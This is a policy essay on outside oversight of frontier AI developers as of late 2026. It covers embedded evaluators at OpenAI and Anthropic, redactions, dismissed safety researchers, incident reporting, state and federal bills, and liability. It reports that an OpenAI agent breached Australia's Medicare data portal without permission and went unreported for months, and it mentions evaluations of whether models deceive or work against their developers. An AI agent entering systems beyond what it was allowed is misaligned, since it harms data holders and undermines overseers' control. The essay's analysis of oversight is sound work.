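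Limits on computing power would also have problems. Anthropic disclosed the same day that it had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10^26 operations, far less than outsiders had assumed. Some researchers want the United States and China to lead an agreement that caps the computing power used in training and verifies compliance by tracking chips. The cap would have to keep falling as methods improved, because a fixed cap would permit more capable models every year.

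The disagreement is partly about how good a measure has to be before anyone acts on it. Under the weak version, a measure that can be gamed doesn't excuse waiting for a perfect one, and a modest limit on loss could start while researchers worked on Kaplan's alternatives. OpenAI has so far asked for a shared limit. It could show that it meant the proposal by adopting a limit alone for a few months, though this would put it at a disadvantage if its rivals carried on. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the industry should police itself at all. He was answering an earlier essay by Amodei, and noted that Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow. A leading company may sincerely want a slower race, but it also has the most to gain if every company keeps its current position.

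The table compares these duties with what OpenAI and Anthropic had done by early December 2026. Much of the evidence comes from the companies themselves, so a rating of "met" is provisional until someone else can check it.

| Duty | What the weak version demands | What the strong version demands | Whether the companies meet it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show safety before release | Test for plausible dangers and give reasons for going ahead | Make a convincing safety case before each release | Weak: largely met. Strong: not met |
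| Treat a danger that nobody can rule out as present | Add safeguards that cost little compared with the possible harm | Hold the model back until tests show that the safeguards work | Weak: met for biology in 2025, disputed for GPT-5.3-Codex. Strong: not clearly met |
| Release in stages that the company can reverse | Start with a small group and hosted access, and withhold dangerous findings | Require evidence of safety at every stage, including internal use | Weak: met for Mythos, Astra's strongest cyber abilities and the cryptographic findings. Strong: not met, as the Hugging Face breach showed |
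| Set stopping conditions in advance | Say what would lead to a pause and explain any decision to continue | Stop by default until the company has shown that the next step is safe | Weak: partly met, since both have paused but mostly by deciding at the time. Strong: proposed by OpenAI for future thresholds, not adopted |
| Collect and keep no more data than needed | State a purpose, set a time limit and delete the rest | Show the need first, and train on chats only if the user has switched this on | Weak: partly met. Strong: not met for Anthropic's personal accounts |

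## Outside checks on these organisations

Most of the evidence that OpenAI and Anthropic take precautions comes from the companies themselves, which weakens any burden of proof placed on them. A burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive, but someone still has to decide whether it is. Suppose Calder must show that fewer than one letter in 10,000 contains a wrong dose. If Calder also counts the wrong doses and decides whether to include those a pharmacist caught in time, the requirement puts little burden on it.

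Even an honest developer that picks its method of analysing a safety test after seeing the results, with a launch date approaching, will pass many more borderline models than an outsider who fixed the method beforehand. Suppose there are five reasonable methods, and a borderline model has an even chance of passing under each. If the five results were independent, the model would pass under at least one of them 97 per cent of the time. Real methods overlap, so the true figure would be lower.

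An outside judge's usefulness depends on what they can see, who can silence them, and what happens if they find a problem. Every check now in use is weak on at least one of these points.

### Assessors inside the companies

Until recently, outside testers usually got access to a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where staff use a model, and testers cannot check those procedures by prompting the finished model.

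An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator who works inside the company with access comparable to its staff's. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to having such assessors, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had started. According to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026), the six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams, and Anthropic encourages employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic compares embedded assessors to the examiners regulators place in the largest banks.

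OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo and Transluce are studying whether its models deceive or work against their developers. METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire is examining what happens inside the models as they train. Much of what outsiders know about the terms of these agreements comes from the assessors' announcements and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

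| Assessor | What it can see | Limits on what it publishes |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams see | Anthropic has no veto but can require redactions in set categories, and METR may say whether it thinks them justified |
| Apollo at OpenAI, four months | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, and approved staff | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
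| Transluce at OpenAI, six weeks | A handful of models, selected tests and many past transcripts | OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce may publish nothing about models used only internally |
| METR at OpenAI | Versions of the model, test results and monitoring records from one training run | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request a delay |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models in training | It reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers and will publish some findings |

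OpenAI has not yet kept Altman's promise of "employee-like access". Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access "is not comparable" to that. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale. She points out that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read Slack, the messaging system where staff discuss their work. If an employee contacts Apollo without being approved by OpenAI, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

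OpenAI replies that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Transluce plans a fuller assessment in early 2027. Mowshowitz credits OpenAI with voluntarily choosing credible partners. But Apollo had argued in September that meaningful testing needs the same access as an employee, and seven weeks later it accepted much less. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, researchers at Nightingale think the limits could leave Apollo unable to reach a definitive finding. Assessors have little bargaining power over access because the company can invite someone else.

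The assessors did obtain permission to describe their own limits, which Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats as an essential part of the agreement. Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal, so readers will know that something is missing but not what it is.

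OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publishing their findings. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants time to fix problems first. That is reasonable for a security flaw, which attackers could exploit before it is fixed, but harder to justify for a finding that the company broke a promise, which nobody can exploit. Companies also replace their models every few months, so after a long delay the public might read about a model only when hardly anyone still uses it.

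OpenAI's terms for acting on a bad finding are in one way stronger than anything Anthropic has announced. Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee, which can hold back a model, although most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. At Anthropic, a bad finding has so far usually led to a correction. In spring 2026, METR (2026) judged that a conclusion in one of Anthropic's Risk Reports was poorly supported, and it expected Anthropic to revise the public version. METR cannot stop Anthropic from training or releasing anything.

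### A verdict without the evidence

METR's first assessment under closer access showed what outsiders can learn when a company lets them see more. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that the company was less sure in a fuller, private version of the report, where it wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". The public statement may have been Anthropic's honest best guess, but it left out this doubt, and only someone who could read both versions would have noticed the omission. The doubt mattered because a doubling was the company's own threshold.

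The public received METR's conclusions without most of the reasons for them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, which is broader than the set categories it had described in October, perhaps because the work began under older terms.

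By contrast, Anthropic could have vetoed all of an earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but removed nothing from it. The three METR researchers had read only Anthropic's internal report, though, so there was less to remove. The more assessors see, the more a company will want to keep unpublished, so giving them access doesn't help the public much unless they also have the right to publish.

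A committee of the British House of Commons asked Anthropic about the redactions in late November. In a letter of 4 December, White (2026), who heads Anthropic's British and Irish business, declined to give the committee either the full assessment or the omitted information. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off. Anthropic has a serious reason for secrecy in this case, because a cautious company should not give its rivals a method for speeding up AI research. But that is a better reason for not publishing the evidence than for withholding it from everyone. A second assessor could read the same material in confidence and announce only whether it agreed with METR.

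Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that people can't develop safety standards if they have to rely on opaque judgement. She works at METR but wrote this in a personal capacity. Accountants can audit a company confidentially because they already agree on what counts as revenue. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control, so researchers need to argue about the evidence in public before an auditor's approval can mean much. Cotra therefore thinks secrecy does more damage now than it would in a mature field.

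### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Employees usually see more than any assessor, but their employer can dismiss them. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The company also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

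The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak says that talking to METR was the job, and reports being told that the problwas the way it was done. In a letter, the researchers said they feared that OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be largely true. A company needs rules about sensitive information even when it goes to a trusted assessor, and an employee might break such a rule while trying to report something important. An outsider judging the case would need to know what the researchers passed on, how clear the rule was, and whether OpenAI punishes people who share similar information for reasons less awkward for the company. OpenAI has the messages and the results of its investigation. Until someone independent reads them, the public has no good grounds for deciding whether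 the researchers were whistleblowers or merely careless.

METR's people began a new assessment at OpenAI weeks after three researchers lost their jobs, at least one of them apparently over how he had dealt with METR. Whoever was right, an employee with doubts about a training run might now prefer to say nothing, so the dismissals probably made the embedded assessors less effective as well.

California's SB 53 bars developers from punishing employees who work on the risk of serious AI incidents if they report a catastrophic danger, or a breach of the law, to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. Outside evaluators such as METR are not on that list, so a researcher who reports a problem to one has less protection, even though an evaluator would be more likely than the attorney general to understand it.

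### The Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by itself) breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of the breach until September. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

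The three-month gap is worrying however one explains it. If OpenAI didn't know for most of that time what its agent had done, its monitoring was poor. If it did know, it should have told the people responsible for the portal. Laws on data breaches usually require whoever held the data to report the breach, but an organisation that hasn't noticed an intrusion can't report it, fix the weakness the agent used, or check whether anybody else had found that weakness.

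On 16 September, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary system for reporting such events, along with six reports of worrying behaviour from the previous six months. Fortune reported that the company had published 19 cases by mid-October. That is more candour than most companies show about their failures, and researchers can learn from the cases. But OpenAI decides which events to include and faces no penalty for leaving one out. Public reports for researchers are also no substitute for warning victims, who need to hear within hours and may not read the company's website.

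It is unclear whether existing law would have closed the gap. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state, or 24 hours if somebody's life is in imminent danger. A model that escapes its developer's control counts as such an incident only if it causes death or injury, or deceives its developer in a way that shows a much greater risk of catastrophe. A breach with minor effects probably falls outside that definition. Even if the definition covered it, the report would go to a California state office, not to the Australian government.

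Outside checks work better in aviation, where investigators study near misses as well as crashes because the same fault may cause both. Airlines can't classify an event as trivial just because everyone landed safely. An equivalent rule for AI would require a developer to notify the system's owner and a regulator whenever its agent entered a system without permission, regardless of the damage. This would be a small burden, especially for companies with few incidents.

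### Laws that enforce a company's own rules

SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, publish information about each new frontier model, and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires safety frameworks and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but it gives companies that sign it an accepted way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories whose models could cause large-scale harm must assess those risks, send their frameworks and safety reports to the EU's AI Office, and report serious incidents within two to fifteen days, depending on the kind of harm.

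These laws let an official see more than the public does, but leave most of the judging to the developers. Gallagher points out that they turned the companies' own frameworks into legal obligations without creating an independent way to verify compliance. A company that breaches SB 53 can be fined up to $1 million. She cites reports that Anthropic's revenue was approaching $20 billion a year, and a company of that size takes in $1 million about every half hour. The AI Act allows much larger fines, up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater.

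Anthropic exposed a weakness more basic than the size of a fine. Just before SB 53 took effect, it published the thinner document that Gallagher criticised, its Frontier Compliance Framework, to comply with the law. It kept the Responsible Scaling Policy as what it calls "our voluntary safety policy".

Anthropic keeps a demanding voluntary policy alongside a more modest one for legal compliance, as any competent lawyer would have suggested. If the state can fine a company for breaking its published promises but sets no minimum for what it must promise, each extra promise is a liability, and the company that promises least can comply most easily. OpenAI instead relied on its main framework for GPT-5.3-Codex and was accused of breaking the law. Anthropic can fairly reply that having two policies is better than weakening both, and that the law never required more.

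### Three bills and a suspended model

By 4 December 2026, members of the US Congress had made three major proposals that would go further, but none had become law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares them. Each proposal would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, provide for evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so the regulator could stop a model but would have fewer standards to judge it by. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. This is a version of the strong precautionary principle, because a developer that could not satisfy the regulator would have to wait. The bill would do less about what a company does with a model before release, which is when the Hugging Face breach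 happened.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to correcting the weaknesses of the embedded assessors. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies, which could not choose or dismiss them. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. So far it is a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would start 18 months after it passed. If developers kept to their 2026 pace, they would release several generations of models in that time.

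The government has shown that it can move faster. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. By 9 November Anthropic had introduced a successor, Fable 5.2, so the order did not keep that line of models off the market for long. But the order showed that a department can interrupt the sale of a named frontier model, which no assessor, trustee or journalist can do.

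Such a power can be abused. Less than four months before the order, the same administration had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and a federal court in California later found that this was unlawful punishment for criticism. That finding doesn't mean the Commerce Department acted for similar reasons in June, but it is a good argument for making any regulator publish its reasons, apply the same tests to every developer, and answer to a court within days. Without those limits, companies might decide that staying on good terms with the government protects them more than being careful does.

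### Paying for the harm afterwards

Liability makes a company pay for harm after it happens, so it doesn't depend on a regulator spotting the danger in advance. Victims of an AI system would usually have to prove negligence, using records that only the developer holds. Strict liability removes that requirement. Under it, for example, a company that blasts rock with dynamite has to pay for its neighbours' broken walls however careful it was.

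The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a template for legislators with no legal force, would apply the same rule to frontier AI. A developer would be strictly liable if its model killed at least 100 people, seriously injured 500, significantly disrupted critical infrastructure or caused $1 billion in property damage. It could not argue in its defence that the model acted on its own. A company that published its model's weights would remain liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophes caused by other people's versions. Victims would have six years to sue after discovering their injury.

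Strict liability might change a developer's behaviour. Suppose a safeguard costs £30 million and prevents harm expected to cost the public £100 million. If victims can prove negligence only one time in five, the safeguard would save the developer an expected £20 million in damages, so a company that considers only its own finances won't buy it. Under strict liability, the safeguard could save the developer the full £100 million, giving it a reason to buy the safeguard even if no regulator knows about it.

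The threat of a lawsuit is weakest for the worst disasters. A company can't pay more than it owns, so beyond that point extra damage costs it nothing, and after a catastrophe there might be no court to sue in. Compulsory insurance would help with mid-sized disasters, since an insurer would want to inspect the developer before setting a price. Victims would still have to show that a particular model caused the harm, and they may need the developer's logs to do so.

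The template's thresholds are also awkward. The shooting at Tumbler Ridge killed eight people besides the attacker, far too few to meet the threshold for deaths, so those families would still have to prove negligence. Tsalidis, who wrote the template, also limits it to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Anthropic says most of its 2026 Claude models needed fewer than that, so a rule aimed at frontier AI could miss much of what one of the three leading companies sells. The SAFE AI Act instead makes developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. That seems to suit a case like the Medicare breach better, though an Australian agency might struggle to rely on an American statute.

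### Trusting the checkers

Each of these checks requires the public to trust somebody else. Gyges (2026) concludes in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR's staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and share a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. METR is also small, and Anthropic can take away whatever authority METR has inside the company.

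METR's strongest claim to independence is its funding. It runs on donations and reports that it accepts no funding from AI companies and no gifts from frontier developers' employees, though it uses a large amount of free computing from the companies. Ordinary auditors are less financially independent, since the businesses they audit pay their fees. But METR needs the companies' goodwill as well as their computing. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR's pilot covering Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, acknowledges this dependence. It also acknowledges that METR offered companies a way to leave quietly and dropped some unflattering claims.

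That admission is evidence of METR's honesty, but it is also a reason to doubt the arrangement, because even a scrupulous assessor can soften a sentence to make sure it gets invited back. Gyges goes too far in suggesting that embedding METR looks like an attempt to sabotage oversight, since within weeks of arriving METR published a finding that embarrassed Anthropic. But the objection about authority is right. A bank cannot expel its examiner for writing a harsh report, whereas Anthropic could end METR's access whenever it liked. A law guaranteeing that access would make METR more independent, even with the same staff.

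Governments have the authority that METR lacks, but they also have their own conflicts of interest. They buy AI for their armies, want their countries' companies to win, and sometimes hold grudges. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is one example.

The public needs checkers with different weaknesses rather than a perfectly trustworthy one, which someone would still have to check. A company can win over a nonprofit more easily than a state attorney general, and a president can pressure a federal department more easily than a court or a foreign regulator. Britain's confirmation of the cryptographic discovery was useful partly because British officials didn't work for either company. This is also a reason to keep state laws in force if Congress passes a federal one. None of the three proposals would override stronger state laws, whereas the White House recommended in March that Congress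 override them without creating federal requirements in their place.

Several assessors are better than one only if they don't all depend on the same organisation's permission. OpenAI's four assessors have different skills, but OpenAI chose all four, set the scope of their work and can redact what they publish. All four could do excellent work and still miss a problem outside that scope.

### Who should write the standards

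Outside checkers also need standards to check against. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who worked on AI in the Trump White House, has said that SB 53 is arguably better for not prescribing technical standards. He thinks the technology changes too fast for policymakers to find the best rules, so technologists should take the lead.

The figure of 10^26 operations is good evidence for his view. SB 53 also uses it to define a frontier model. It looked like a sensible dividing line until developers learned to build stronger models with less computing. A legislature that had written particular safety tests into law in 2025 might now be forcing companies to run tests that their models have learned to recognise. Gallagher concedes that policymakers probably shouldn't write the technical standards, but objects that the technologists who have written them so far work for the companies that must follow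 them.

Ball's argument doesn't require that. In the US, a board of specialists overseen by a federal regulator writes the accounting rules, rather than the companies that follow them. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed something similar for AI. The government would set the required results, such as a maximum acceptable risk of a model being stolen, and license private bodies that competed to develop ways of achieving them. Technologists would still design the tests, and could change them within weeks if a new model made the old ones useless.

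Competition between private checkers has gone badly before. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks could take their mortgage securities to whichever agency would rate them highest, and the agencies knew this. If AI developers could choose their regulator in the same way, the most lenient one would get the most business. To prevent this, the government would have to assign developers to regulators, or withdraw the licence of any regulator that kept approving models that later caused serious harm.
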